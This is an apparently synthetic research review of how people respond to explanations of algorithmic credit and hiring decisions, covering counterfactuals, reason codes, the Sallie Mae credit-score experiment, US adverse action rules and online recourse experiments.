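# How people respond to explanations of algorithmic decisions: evidence on which disclosures help them act

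## Explanations, responses and how effective action is measured

Banks, employers, schools and online platforms use algorithms to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. The algorithm turns facts about a person (income, exam results, the text of a post) into a score or category, which the organisation then uses to decide, for example, whether to grant a loan or remove a post. The person the decision is about is the decision subject. The distinction between decision subjects and the staff who work with the system, such as loan officers and moderators, matters because studies of how "users" respond to explanations often give participants the loan officer's role.

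In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed three aims for explaining an algorithmic decision to the person it affects: to help them understand the decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change to get a better result next time. None of these aims requires the person to know how the algorithm works internally.

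Few studies measure whether explanations help people act. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI, the field that builds explanations of what algorithms do. Only 128 of them (0.7%) included a study with human participants.

### One refused loan

An invented lender scores applicants with a simple rule. Money is in units of $10,000, and the lender approves anyone with 20 points or more:

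points = 4 × income − 3 × debts + 2 × years in the job

An applicant earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has been in her job for three years. She scores 16 − 6 + 6 = 16 points, and the lender refuses her. The average approved applicant earns $50,000, owes $10,000, has been in the job for four years and scores 25 points.

| | Applicant's points | Average approved applicant's points | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
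| Income | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Debts | −6 | −3 | 3 |
| Years in the job | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 25 | 9 |

A feature attribution explains a decision by showing how much each factor contributed to it, often as bars. Here the lender would draw bars of 4, 3 and 2, which add up to the 9 points between this applicant and the average approved one, although she needs only 4 more points to pass.

Reason codes, also called principal reasons, are a short ranked list of the factors that counted most against a person, such as income, debts and length of employment. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons of this kind. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is "not likely to be helpful". The lender may pick the factors on which the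 applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who narrowly passed.

The choice of comparison group can change the explanation even when the applicant, the rule and the refusal stay the same. Suppose that people who only just pass earn $40,000, owe $10,000 and have three and a half years in the job, for a total of 20 points. Compared with them, the applicant falls short by 3 points for debts, 1 for years in the job and none for income. Debts now head the list and income has dropped off it.

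A counterfactual explanation describes changes to a person's data that would have produced the other decision. One example is "Had your income been $50,000, we would have approved the loan", since $10,000 more income brings 4 more points. Others could begin "Had you been in your job for five years" or "Had you owed about $6,700". Wachter and colleagues preferred the smallest change that flips the result, which requires a way to weigh a dollar against a year, but they also thought that several different counterfactuals would often be more helpful than one. Their formal definition requires every other variable to stay the same.

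In practice, the other variables change too. Suppose the applicant follows the income counterfactual by finding a new job at $50,000. Her years in the job fall to zero, and she now has 20 − 6 + 0 = 14 points, two fewer than when the lender turned her down. If she had stayed in her old job for a year and got a $5,000 raise, she would have had 18 − 6 + 8 = 20 points and received the loan, with an income well below the figure in the letter. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) made this argument with the same two factors, income and length of employment, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Their broader claim is that a change in a feature (a column in the lender's data) is not an action. They also distinguish reason codes, which justify a refusal by naming what dominated it, from counterfactuals, which offer guidance for the next attempt.

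A directive explanation also names the steps to take. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes specific directives ("pay off your car loan") from generic ones ("reduce your total debt"), and contrasts both with a counterfactual that gives only the income needed. For the invented loan, a specific directive might read: "Stay with your employer, take on paid overtime, and apply again once you earn $50,000."

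Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, distinguish two questions a rejected loan applicant might ask: why did the lender reject me, and what can I do to get the loan in future? The lender can answer the first question from its scoring rule alone. The second is harder because the lender must also know how the applicant's circumstances affect one another, for instance that changing jobs resets tenure, which the scoring rule doesn't show.

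An organisation can also disclose less than any of this, or more:

- A bare score is the number 16, perhaps with the pass mark beside it.
- A prediction of one's chances is the share of similar people who succeed. It is most useful before applying, when the person can still decide not to.
- The full rule is the formula and the cut-off, from which the applicant can work out every counterfactual for herself, combinations included.

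Firms tend to withhold the full rule to protect trade secrets and to stop people from gaming it. Barocas and colleagues observe that a firm reveals the rule anyway if it gives out enough counterfactuals. From the two in the example ($10,000 more income, or two more years in the job), the applicant can already infer that this lender treats a year in the job as equivalent to $5,000 of income.

### What a refused applicant can do

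An applicant can respond to an unfavourable decision in five broad ways: make a real change, game the measure, contest the decision, go elsewhere or give up.

Three responses to an explanation can look identical in the lender's data, so a researcher who counts only approvals cannot tell them apart. If the debt on the applicant's file falls by $15,000, she has 20.5 points and passes. She can pay off the debt. Researchers call this recourse, which means changing one's circumstances so that the next decision is favourable. She can also move the loan into her brother's name the week before she reapplies and go on paying it. This is gaming, which means changing what the system measures without changing what the measure is meant to capture. Or she can show that she repaid the loan last year and that the lender's file is out of date. This is contesting, which means seeking to have a past decision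 corrected, and it requires no change in her circumstances.

Going elsewhere means applying to a lender that weighs the factors differently or has a lower cut-off. Giving up means no longer seeking the loan. Either can be reasonable. Someone who would need to double her income to qualify may be right to stop trying, and an explanation that leads her to stop early saves her time.

The form of the explanation affects how the loan applicant can respond. If the lender's letter mentions only that a higher income would have changed the decision, she has no reason to suspect an error in the debt figure. A bar chart with a large bar for debts might lead her to check it.

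Interviews with professionals show that five is a coarse count. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers, for 72 minutes on average. Each saw a mock screen with non-working buttons. The doctors' screen came from an imagined system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers' from one that places students in courses. The interviewees described what they would do with the information on the screen and what else they would want. From the transcripts, the researchers identified 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that interviewees linked to them.

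Thirty of the 60 actions are mental, such as setting expectations, comparing the output with other knowledge or deciding whether to rely on the system. Seventeen happen outside the system, such as consulting a colleague, looking for information elsewhere, trying to influence regulation or ceasing to use the system. The other thirteen happen inside it, including correcting data and asking for support. Mental actions came up 2,190 times in the coded interviews, compared with 270 for actions outside the system and 200 for actions within it. One doctor, asked what they would do after seeing the model's variables, answered "I think I would trust the application more" and conceded that this was not really a verb.

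When the question is whether explanations help people get a better outcome, trusting something more is better counted as a change of mind than as an action. Most of the catalogue then consists of changes of mind. In the remainder, interviewees most often tied action outside the system to information about how to get help and what would happen after they asked for it, not to information about the model's reasoning.

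However, the participants were users of AI, and the decisions affected their patients and students rather than themselves, which may be why none of the 60 actions involves gaming. They were also describing what they would do in an imagined case. The catalogue is therefore good evidence of the range of things people might do with an explanation, but not of how often they do them.

### Six things a study can measure

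Studies of explanations differ widely in what they count as success. From the easiest measure to the most demanding, with the refused applicant as the example:

1. Liking: she rates the lender's letter as helpful, satisfying or trustworthy.
2. Understanding: she can predict what the lender would decide if the figures were different.
3. Stated willingness: she says that she would stay in her job for two more years to qualify.
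4. A plan chosen in an experiment: she picks one plan from several, for herself or for an imaginary applicant.
5. Observed behaviour: her debts actually fall, or she actually reapplies.
6. A changed decision: the lender approves her.

This can be thought of as a ladder of evidence, where a good result on one rung does not establish a good result on the next, and each gap between rungs has its own cause. The rungs are not a causal chain, because a person can get the loan by following a directive that she dislikes and does not understand.

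Liking is the easiest measure to collect data on. In the 2021 study by Singh and colleagues, 54 online workers played a loan officer and ranked three explanations for each of 15 loan decisions. The specific directive came first in about 50% of the rankings, the generic directive in 26% and the counterfactual in 24%. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), roughly 200 people rated counterfactuals on a range of qualities. The best predictors of overall satisfaction were trust and how feasible the change seemed, though nobody had to carry the change out.

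Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) later developed a questionnaire, described in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, to measure whether people can use an explanation to identify actions that would change the decision. They tested it with 165 online workers. Those who compared explanations in pairs judged directives more actionable than counterfactuals. Others imagined themselves as loan applicants and scored each explanation on seven questions. Their scores for directives and counterfactuals did not differ significantly on five of the seven, including whether the explanation helped them identify a feasible action. The researchers state that they measured perceived actionability, and that further studies are needed to show how well it matches what people can actually do.

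People can prefer one kind of explanation without learning more from it. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, showed 127 people a simulated app's verdicts on whether drinkers were over the legal limit to drive. Some participants read counterfactuals (on 3 units rather than 5, John would have been fit to drive), some read causal explanations (he was over because he drank 5 units), and some read only a description of the result. All of them then predicted the app's verdicts on new cases without explanations. Counterfactuals produced better predictions than bare descriptions, but no better than causal explanations. People nevertheless found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. A lender that chose its letters by customer satisfaction would therefore choose counterfactuals, although its customers would learn no more from them than from causal explanations.

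Participants in that study also understood explanations about categories (a full or an empty stomach) more easily than explanations about quantities. This is a difficulty for lending, where income and debt are quantities. In a loan task reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones.

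Understanding an explanation does not guarantee a good choice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments that used the same pictures of food. In one, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would judge a plate to be above a given share of fat. In the other, people made that judgement themselves, with the AI's advice. The explanation was either a set of similar plates or a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. People predicting the AI's judgement preferred the similar plates and trusted them more. People deciding for themselves preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but caught the AI's mistakes better with the similar plates. People may also understand an explanation but be unable to act on it in time. For example, a loan applicant may understand that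 she would qualify after two more years in her job, but need the money in the spring.

The evidence on whether people act on their intentions comes from psychology in general, much of it from studies of health habits such as exercise and diet. In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) report an average correlation of 0.42 between people's intentions and their later behaviour across 465 studies, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers controlled for past behaviour, it was 0.22. Correlations cannot show that intentions cause behaviour, so experiments that change people's intentions are stronger evidence. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 such experiments and found that an average shift of 0.66 standard deviations in intention went with a shift of 0.36 in behaviour, a little over half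 as much.

Intentions may be an even weaker guide to what refused applicants will do. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict behaviour less well as the goal gets harder, and that in health studies the link is weaker among people in deprived circumstances. Someone refused a loan because of low income and high debts has a hard goal and few resources to pursue it. Choosing a plan in an experiment is more definite than saying yes to one, because participants must rank the options, but it takes as little effort as stating an intention.

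Even a person who does everything asked of her may not get a different decision. The route she takes may worsen another factor, as the job change did. The decision rule may also have changed by the time she is ready. Paying down debts takes months, and *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that inflation, seasonal swings in loan interest or a model update can occur in the meantime. In its tests, plans from current methods, including methods designed to be robust, failed more often when the trend in the underlying data was stronger.

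A sound plan can also fail because other applicants are acting on similar advice. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulates many agents who follow their recommendations at once and compete for the favourable outcome as newcomers keep arriving. Recourse stayed reliable over time in only a small set of the configurations. No real borrowers took part, so the simulations show how a sound plan can fail but not how often it does. If the invented lender could fund only a limited number of loans, and enough refused applicants raised their incomes as advised, it might lift the cut-off to 22. An applicant who came back with $50,000 a year, the income given in her letter, would have 20 points and be refused again.

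## Credit scores shown to borrowers with the reasons behind them

In lending, researchers can see what people do after a disclosure without asking them. Credit bureaus, the companies that compile records of people's borrowing, routinely log late payments and new accounts. If a lender explains something to a random group of its customers, researchers can check the bureau's files a year later to see whether that group behaved differently.

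*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) used credit files to follow 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender.

### What Sallie Mae sent and what borrowers did

The Fair Isaac Corporation uses a secret formula to compute FICO scores from people's credit files, and US lenders use the scores to judge how likely someone is to repay. Paying on time accounts for 35% of the score and the length of the credit history for 15%. The rest depends on debts, the mix of credit types and recent applications for credit.

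In June 2015 Sallie Mae began showing customers their credit scores on a web page behind a login. Beside the score, each borrower saw a scale of possible scores and two reason codes, such as "Number of accounts with delinquency" or "Length of time accounts have been established". Any customer could look, but many probably did not know the page existed, so the experiment varied who was told about it. Sallie Mae emailed a random 90% or so of the borrowers every quarter to say that an updated score was ready, with a link to log in. It sent the rest nothing. For privacy reasons, the emails never contained the score.

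The borrowers were 25 years old on average, and just over half were still studying. Their average score was 674, compared with a national average of 700. About 14% had been at least 30 days late on some account in the previous six months.

Most of them ignored the emails. Over the first year, 48% of the emailed borrowers opened at least one, and 21% looked at the score page, compared with 12% of those who got no emails. The results after one year were:

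| Outcome | Borrowers not emailed | Effect of being emailed | Estimated effect of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the score page | 12.4% | +8.1 percentage points | |
| At least 30 days late on an account in the past six months | 17.5% | −0.7 points | −9.0 points |
| FICO score | 676 | +0.7 | +8.2 |
| Score of 620 or more | 82.2% | +0.4 points | +5.1 points |
| Has a credit card or similar account | 75.8% | +0.3 points | +3.6 points |

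Being emailed had a small effect, measured by comparing everyone Sallie Mae emailed with everyone it did not, including the majority who never saw their scores. For every 1,000 borrowers emailed, about seven fewer were late on a payment, and about four more had a score of at least 620, a common cut-off for mortgages. The evidence for an increase in account holding is weaker, because the increase was no longer statistically significant after Homonoff and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Card balances and the share of the credit limit in use did not change measurably.

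The emails reduced late payment by 0.73 percentage points and increased the share of borrowers who looked at the page by 8.13 points. If the emails affected borrowers only by getting them to look, then looking reduced late payment by an estimated 9.0 points (0.73 divided by 0.0813) among those who looked because of an email. That would be about half the late-payment rate among borrowers who got no emails.

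But an email from a lender, or even just its subject line, may also remind people that they have a loan to repay. If everyone who opened an email was affected, whether or not they logged in, the same reduction works out to 1.5 points per opener. So 9.0 points is best read as the high end of the effect that looking at the score could have had. The estimate is also imprecise, since the reported standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 4 to 14 points.

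The estimate is also limited to people who look at their score only when prompted. We can't use it to predict what would happen if a lender showed the score directly to the 79% of emailed customers who never looked in the first year.

The benefit was concentrated among people with fairly poor credit. Borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638, the second-lowest tenth, cut their late payments by 3.2 points, against an average of 0.4 across the other nine tenths. The lowest tenth had plenty of late payments to reduce, but two-thirds of their overdue accounts were already 90 days or more behind, compared with one-third in the tenth above. Perhaps a prompt is enough to help someone catch up after one missed bill but not after several. With ten groups to compare, though, one may stand out partly by chance.

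The effect on late payment peaked 12 to 15 months after the first email, then shrank, and was no longer statistically significant by the end of the second year. The gain in credit scores was more persistent.

### The score, the reasons or the reminder

Borrowers who followed the link in the email saw a score and two reasons for it, but the email may itself have worked as a reminder. Sallie Mae had no group that got emails with no score to view, and none that saw the score without the reasons, so it could not directly separate the effects of the email, the score and the reasons. Homonoff and colleagues looked for indirect evidence instead.

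About 30% of borrowers had reason codes they could not act on, such as a short credit history. The emails reduced late payment by 0.4 points among these borrowers, a result significant only at the 10% level, and by 0.9 points among borrowers with a code they could act on. This is what one would expect if useful reasons help, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Sallie Mae took the codes from each borrower's own file rather than assigning them at random, so a borrower whose code mentioned a late payment also had a late payment to clear. The comparison does suggest that the codes do not explain all of the improvement, because borrowers whose codes did not mention late payment also became less likely to pay late, by 0.55 points.

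To test whether the emails worked as reminders, Sallie Mae stopped sending them to a separate group of 37,393 borrowers after three quarters. Those borrowers soon checked their scores no more often than people who had never been emailed. A year later, the reduction in late payment was 0.35 points in this group and 0.51 points among borrowers still getting emails, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits a one-off change, such as setting up automatic payments, better than a need for constant prompting, though the first three emails could still have worked purely as reminders.

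The wording of the emails made no difference either. Some borrowers read that lenders use the score to assess them, and others that many of their peers were "building strong financial futures". Both groups did about as well as those who got the plain version.

A survey offers some evidence on what borrowers learned. A year into the experiment, Sallie Mae asked all of them about their scores and about credit in general. Only 3,511 replied, fewer than 1%, and those who did were older and had better scores than the rest. The survey asked for the borrower's own score within a band of 100 to 150 points:

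| Answer | Not emailed | Change among those emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Right band | 51.5% | +7.1 points |
| Did not know | 22.7% | −4.3 points |
| Too high | 10.8% | −3.4 points |
| Too low | 14.9% | no significant change |

Homonoff and colleagues conclude that the emails corrected overoptimism, and the fact that overestimates fell without a matching drop in underestimates supports this. But more borrowers underestimated their scores than overestimated them, and the group that shrank most was those who had no idea what their score was.

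They also make a rough estimate that better knowledge of the score explains between a quarter and a half of the fall in late payment. The estimate relies on the fact that, among borrowers who got no emails, those who knew their scores paid late less often. That could be because careful people are more likely both to know their scores and to pay on time.

The emails had no measurable effect on people's knowledge of how to improve a score. Most respondents already knew, and 98% of those who got no emails recognised that paying bills on time is good for their credit. If the emails worked by informing people rather than reminding them, the useful information was probably where their credit stood. A borrower who already knows what steps to take may therefore gain more from learning that her credit is worse than she thought than from a directive explanation.

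Homonoff and colleagues cite another study with similar findings, in which researchers tried several disclosures on credit card customers. Only a warning about the customer's own low score changed behaviour.

The experiment has two larger limits. First, the researchers could see only what reaches a credit file. If a borrower emptied her savings to pay a card on time, the file would show only an improvement. Second, no lender had turned these borrowers down. They already had their loans and could look at their scores at leisure. In the survey, 73% of those who got no emails had still seen their score somewhere in the past year.

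### The refusal letter

People who have just been refused credit are in a different position, and US law entitles them to an explanation. An adverse action notice is the letter a lender must send when it turns down an application. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it, and Regulation B, the rule that implements the act, sets out the details. The lender normally has 30 days. The letter must contain:

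- the decision, the lender's name and address, and a statement that the law forbids discrimination in lending
- the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or notice that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days
- if a credit report contributed to the refusal, the name of the company that supplied it, together with the applicant's rights to a free copy and to dispute mistakes

The requirement to name the supplier matters more as lenders use new kinds of data. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026), a trade press article, covers a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. The article adds that a refused applicant's rights over a rental record depend on how the lender obtained it.

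When Congress required lenders in 1976 to give reasons for refusing credit, the Senate committee behind the change predicted "a pervasive and valuable educational benefit". Refused applicants would learn where their credit fell short, and could correct the mistake if the lender had relied on wrong information. In this report's terms, the letters were meant to support both recourse and contesting.

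Applicants learn little from these reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant scored too low, but it doesn't have to say what would have been enough. The applicant in the invented example might read "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "length of employment", without being told what income, debt or length of employment would have been acceptable.

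Complex models make it harder to explain credit decisions, because a lender may struggle to work out which factors counted. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons however complicated their algorithms are. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender may not simply tick reasons on the bureau's sample form if they are not the real ones.

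Neither circular is now in force. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, among 67 guidance documents covered by the notice *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It explained that its policy was no longer to issue guidance of this kind and that it might reinstate some of the documents after a review, but it did not dispute their content.

The duty itself comes from the act and Regulation B, so it still applies. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the changes listed on the CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, not the refusal letter. Lenders that use machine learning must still give specific reasons, but they now have less official advice on how to produce them.

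One trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), describes a May 2026 circular that restates the duty for such models. The circular is unconfirmed, and the description is so close to the 2022 circular that Liput may have meant that one.

From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This would help an applicant whose file still lists a loan she has repaid.

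Congress predicted fifty years ago that adverse action notices would have an educational benefit. But no study appears to have measured how many people reapply, pay down debt, dispute their credit report, try another lender or give up after receiving one, or whether more specific reasons would change what they do.

A lender could test this without much difficulty by randomly varying the wording of its letters and following refused applicants in the credit bureau's files, much as Sallie Mae did with its borrowers. Researchers have compared reasons with other kinds of explanation, but in laboratory tasks where participants had no loan at stake.

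The Sallie Mae result is the nearest substitute for evidence on refusal letters, but it is hard to say whether it overstates or understates how much people respond to them. Someone who has just been refused has a stronger motive to act than a student glancing at a score, but is also more likely to be in serious financial trouble, and the Sallie Mae borrowers who were furthest behind responded less than those just above them. The letter also comes only once, whereas borrowers could revisit the score page every quarter.

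### Whether the usual advice works

Even a borrower who does exactly what a reason code implies may not benefit. An applicant whose lender cites a short or thin credit history, for example, is commonly advised to open an account and pay it off reliably, and some lenders sell credit builder loans for this purpose. The lender keeps the loan money in a locked account while the borrower makes monthly payments, reports those payments to the credit bureaus, and releases the money as the loan is paid off. The borrower ends up with some savings and a record of repayment.

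Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2023) tested a credit-builder loan in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, with about 1,500 members of a credit union in St Louis. They randomly encouraged some members to take the loan and compared the two groups' credit records afterwards. On average, the loan had no effect on whether people had a credit score or on how high the score was.

The average combined two opposite results. Members who had no other loans when the study began did better with the credit builder loan, and those who already had loans did worse. One likely reason is that the new loan adds a monthly bill. Someone with no debts can show that she pays on time, while someone whose budget is already tight may fall behind on the new loan or an old one.

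The job-change problem from the invented example also arises with real borrowers, but here the harm depends on existing debts, which the lender can see. A reason code such as "too few accounts" could go to borrowers with and without existing debts, and the obvious response, opening an account, would help one group and hurt the other. Advice based partly on existing debts could avoid this, but a ranked list of reasons has no place for it.

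### Warning borrowers that repayment will count

Sallie Mae's borrowers learned their scores after years of building them, but a lender can also tell people in advance which actions will go on their credit record. In April 2017, Liao, Martin and colleagues ran two randomised trials of such a warning with Quant Group, a Chinese platform that matches borrowers with lenders for small loans (*What If borrowers were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, 2021).

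The warning was one sentence in a text message, telling borrowers that the lender would report their repayments and defaults to the credit registry at China's central bank. This was news to many of them. Some of the platform's lenders reported to the registry and others had no way to do so, but their seven-page contracts used similar wording, so a first-time borrower could hardly tell which kind of lender she had. Both trials used new borrowers and loans from a single lender that did report, so the warning was true.

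One trial tested the warning on 1,464 people who had just taken out a loan, typically a few hundred dollars over three months. The message confirming the transfer included the warning for 332 of them. Of those warned, 5.1% defaulted, meaning they still hadn't paid two months after the due date, compared with 11.4% of the others. The gap was 5.9 percentage points after adjustment for differences between the groups, such as the larger share of women among those warned. This is a striking result for one sentence, but the warned group was small, and only about 17 people in it defaulted.

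The other trial gave the warning earlier, to 1,189 of 2,631 people who had not yet accepted loans the platform had approved. Among those who went on to borrow, 7.7% of the warned group defaulted, compared with 11.6% of the unwarned group.

The warning does not seem to have lowered the default rate by scaring off people who doubted that they could repay. Slightly more of the warned group took the loan (76.1% against 74.0%), though the difference could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for borrowers' characteristics, Liao and colleagues put the increase at 3.3 points and treat it as real. They suggest that borrowers welcomed the chance to build a record that other lenders could see, instead of depending on the one lender who knew that they paid. Since the increase is significant only after adjustment, it is safer to conclude only that the warning did not put people off. Defaults also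 fell by a similar amount whether borrowers got the warning before or after taking the loan, which again suggests that the warning changed how people repaid and not who borrowed.

The warning cut defaults by a third to a half, a much larger effect than that of Sallie Mae's emails, which cut late payments by 4%. Delivery probably explains some of the gap, since the warning was in the text message itself and the score was behind a login that most borrowers never used. Novelty may matter too, because nearly all the Americans surveyed already knew that paying on time was good for their credit, whereas many of the Chinese borrowers could not have known whether anyone was keeping a record.

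Fewer defaults help the lender, but it is less clear that they help the borrower. The platform charged about 6.8% a month including fees, and its customers often borrowed to pay off other debts, so some of those who repaid may have used another expensive loan to do it. Liao and colleagues had no data on what borrowers did afterwards, including whether a clean record at the registry got them cheaper credit.

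## Reasons or a suggested plan: experiments on reapplying after a rejection

There are no trials with real refusal letters, so the most direct comparison of reasons with plans comes from *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). In its three online experiments, people helped rejected internship applicants prepare a second application, which a fixed rule then accepted or rejected.

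Computer scientists have published more than 350 methods for generating counterfactuals, many of them meant for people who want to reverse a decision. Most of this work is based on the assumption that a counterfactual is the best thing to give such a person. Upadhyay and colleagues tested that assumption.

### The task and its hidden rule

Participants played the role of a college career counsellor. In each task they saw the résumé of a student whom a company had rejected for an internship, along with feedback from the hiring manager explaining the rejection. The résumé showed 0 to 5 stars for each of four skills. Participants then chose up to four courses from a timetable covering the next three semesters. Each course added one star to a skill.

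The counsellor had to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The instructions described the students as the first in their families to attend college, short of money for rent, and bound to drop out if their landlords evicted them. The participant earned 10 cents for each successful application if the courses fitted into one semester, 5 cents for two and 1 cent for three, and nothing for a failed application. No successful plan fitted into one semester, so a successful application earned either 5 cents or 1 cent.

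The hiring rule was a logistic regression, a statistical model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It accepted any student whose total passed a cut-off, much as the invented lender did. The weights, which participants never saw, were 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 points per star. The names and order of the skills changed from task to task. Suppose they are algebra, calculus, statistics and geometry, from the highest weight to the lowest.

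Every student needed at least three more stars to get in, and each had seven combinations of courses that would be enough. The seven below are consistent with this for a student who is 2.1 points short and can add at most two stars to any one skill.

| Algebra courses | Calculus | Statistics | Geometry | Points gained | Semesters if algebra starts late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 3 |
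| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.1 | 2 |

The counterfactual described the accepted résumé closest to the student's own, which in this example has two more stars in algebra and one more in calculus (the plan in the top row). The reason codes were a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most (algebra, calculus, statistics), without numbers or a target.

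The hiring rule took no account of when the college taught each course. With an aligned timetable, all seven plans fitted into two semesters. With a misaligned one, the college did not teach algebra, the most important skill, in the first semester. Students could then take only one algebra course by the end of the second, so the six plans with two algebra courses ran into a third semester. Only the plan in the bottom row could be finished in two. A student who copied the counterfactual still got the internship, but a semester later than necessary.

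Before the real tasks, participants practised on misaligned timetables, and the software invited them to try again if their plan failed or took three semesters. They therefore had some warning that the obvious plan might not be the quickest.

### What the counsellors achieved

Each experiment compared reason codes with one alternative, which was a single counterfactual in Experiment 1, a feature attribution in Experiment 2 and a pair of counterfactuals in Experiment 3. Every participant worked through all combinations of explanation and timetable type in random order, with three students for each combination. After excluding people who failed an attention check, Upadhyay and colleagues had 100, 100 and 102 participants.

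| Explanation | Applications accepted | Semesters, aligned timetable | Semesters, misaligned timetable | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | | |
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| **Experiment 2** | | | | |
| Feature attribution | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
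| **Experiment 3** | | | | |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
| Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

Upadhyay and colleagues had predicted that counterfactuals would get more students accepted than reason codes, because a counterfactual is a plan that guarantees acceptance if copied exactly. In Experiment 1, there was no measurable difference between the two. The counterfactual applications that failed, about one in five, must have come from people who altered or misread the plan.

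The two explanations led to plans that differed in speed. When the timetable was misaligned, every successful plan took either two or three semesters. Successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual, so only about one in ten took two semesters, compared with about half with reason codes. When the timetable was aligned, the counterfactual had a small but statistically significant advantage.

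In Experiment 2, Upadhyay and colleagues tried to improve the ranked list by adding a bar for each skill, with its length in proportion to the skill's weight but no numbers. The bars did not significantly raise acceptance, and with a misaligned timetable they led to slightly slower plans. Participants' comments suggest why. One took two courses in the top skill because its bar was almost twice as long as the others, and with a misaligned timetable the second course in the top skill adds the extra semester.

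The bars slowed down only the participants who scored high on a short questionnaire about enjoying mental effort. They averaged 2.60 semesters with the bars and 2.45 with reason codes, while everyone else took about as long with either (2.66 and 2.62). Upadhyay and colleagues suspect that the high scorers paid more attention to the lengths of the bars, which would mean that the extra information misled the people who used it most.

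In Experiment 3, participants saw two counterfactuals side by side, and acceptance was nearly 16 percentage points higher than with reason codes. Some of that gap may be due to chance, since acceptance with the same reason codes was five to seven points higher in the earlier experiments, but the difference held for every kind of timetable. When neither suggested plan could be finished in two semesters, though, participants almost always took three.

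This experiment also had an intermediate timetable, in which one of the two suggested plans took two semesters and the other took three. Participants picked the quicker plan and averaged 2.13 semesters, versus 2.34 with reason codes. Offering several plans therefore works well if one of them happens to suit the person.

### Why people stuck to the plan

After their last task, participants wrote down how they had chosen the courses. Most of those given a counterfactual had followed it closely. A minority had altered it to save time, guessing that extra stars in a strong skill would make up for missing stars in a weak one.

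Participants given reason codes mentioned time more often. They usually began with the top skill, and if the college taught it late, many moved on to the next one on the list. One participant chose spring courses in the second-ranked skill over summer courses in the top one, saying that time mattered more. In the example, someone reasoning this way would put algebra first but find that only one algebra course fits, and so would take two courses in calculus and one in statistics, which is the quick plan. The counsellor could use the ranking, but not the counterfactual, to decide what to try when algebra was not available.

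The ranking also didn't prevent some sensible-looking mistakes. Some participants took one course in each skill, which adds 1.8 points under the hidden rule, too few for any of these students to be accepted.

Upadhyay and colleagues interpret the result as over-reliance on the counterfactual. Another possible reason is caution. The counterfactual gave participants one plan that would work but little information about others, so departing from it was a gamble. At the experiment's bonus rates the gamble was worth taking, since a chance at five cents is worth more on average than a certain one cent if the chance of success is better than one in five. But participants may have cared more about getting the student in than about earning four more cents.

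An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving people both a plan that works and a ranking of the skills. If people stick to the plan out of caution, the ranking should make them more willing to adapt it, but if they are fixated on the plan, they will follow it anyway. None of the three experiments included this combination, although a lender could easily put both in one letter.

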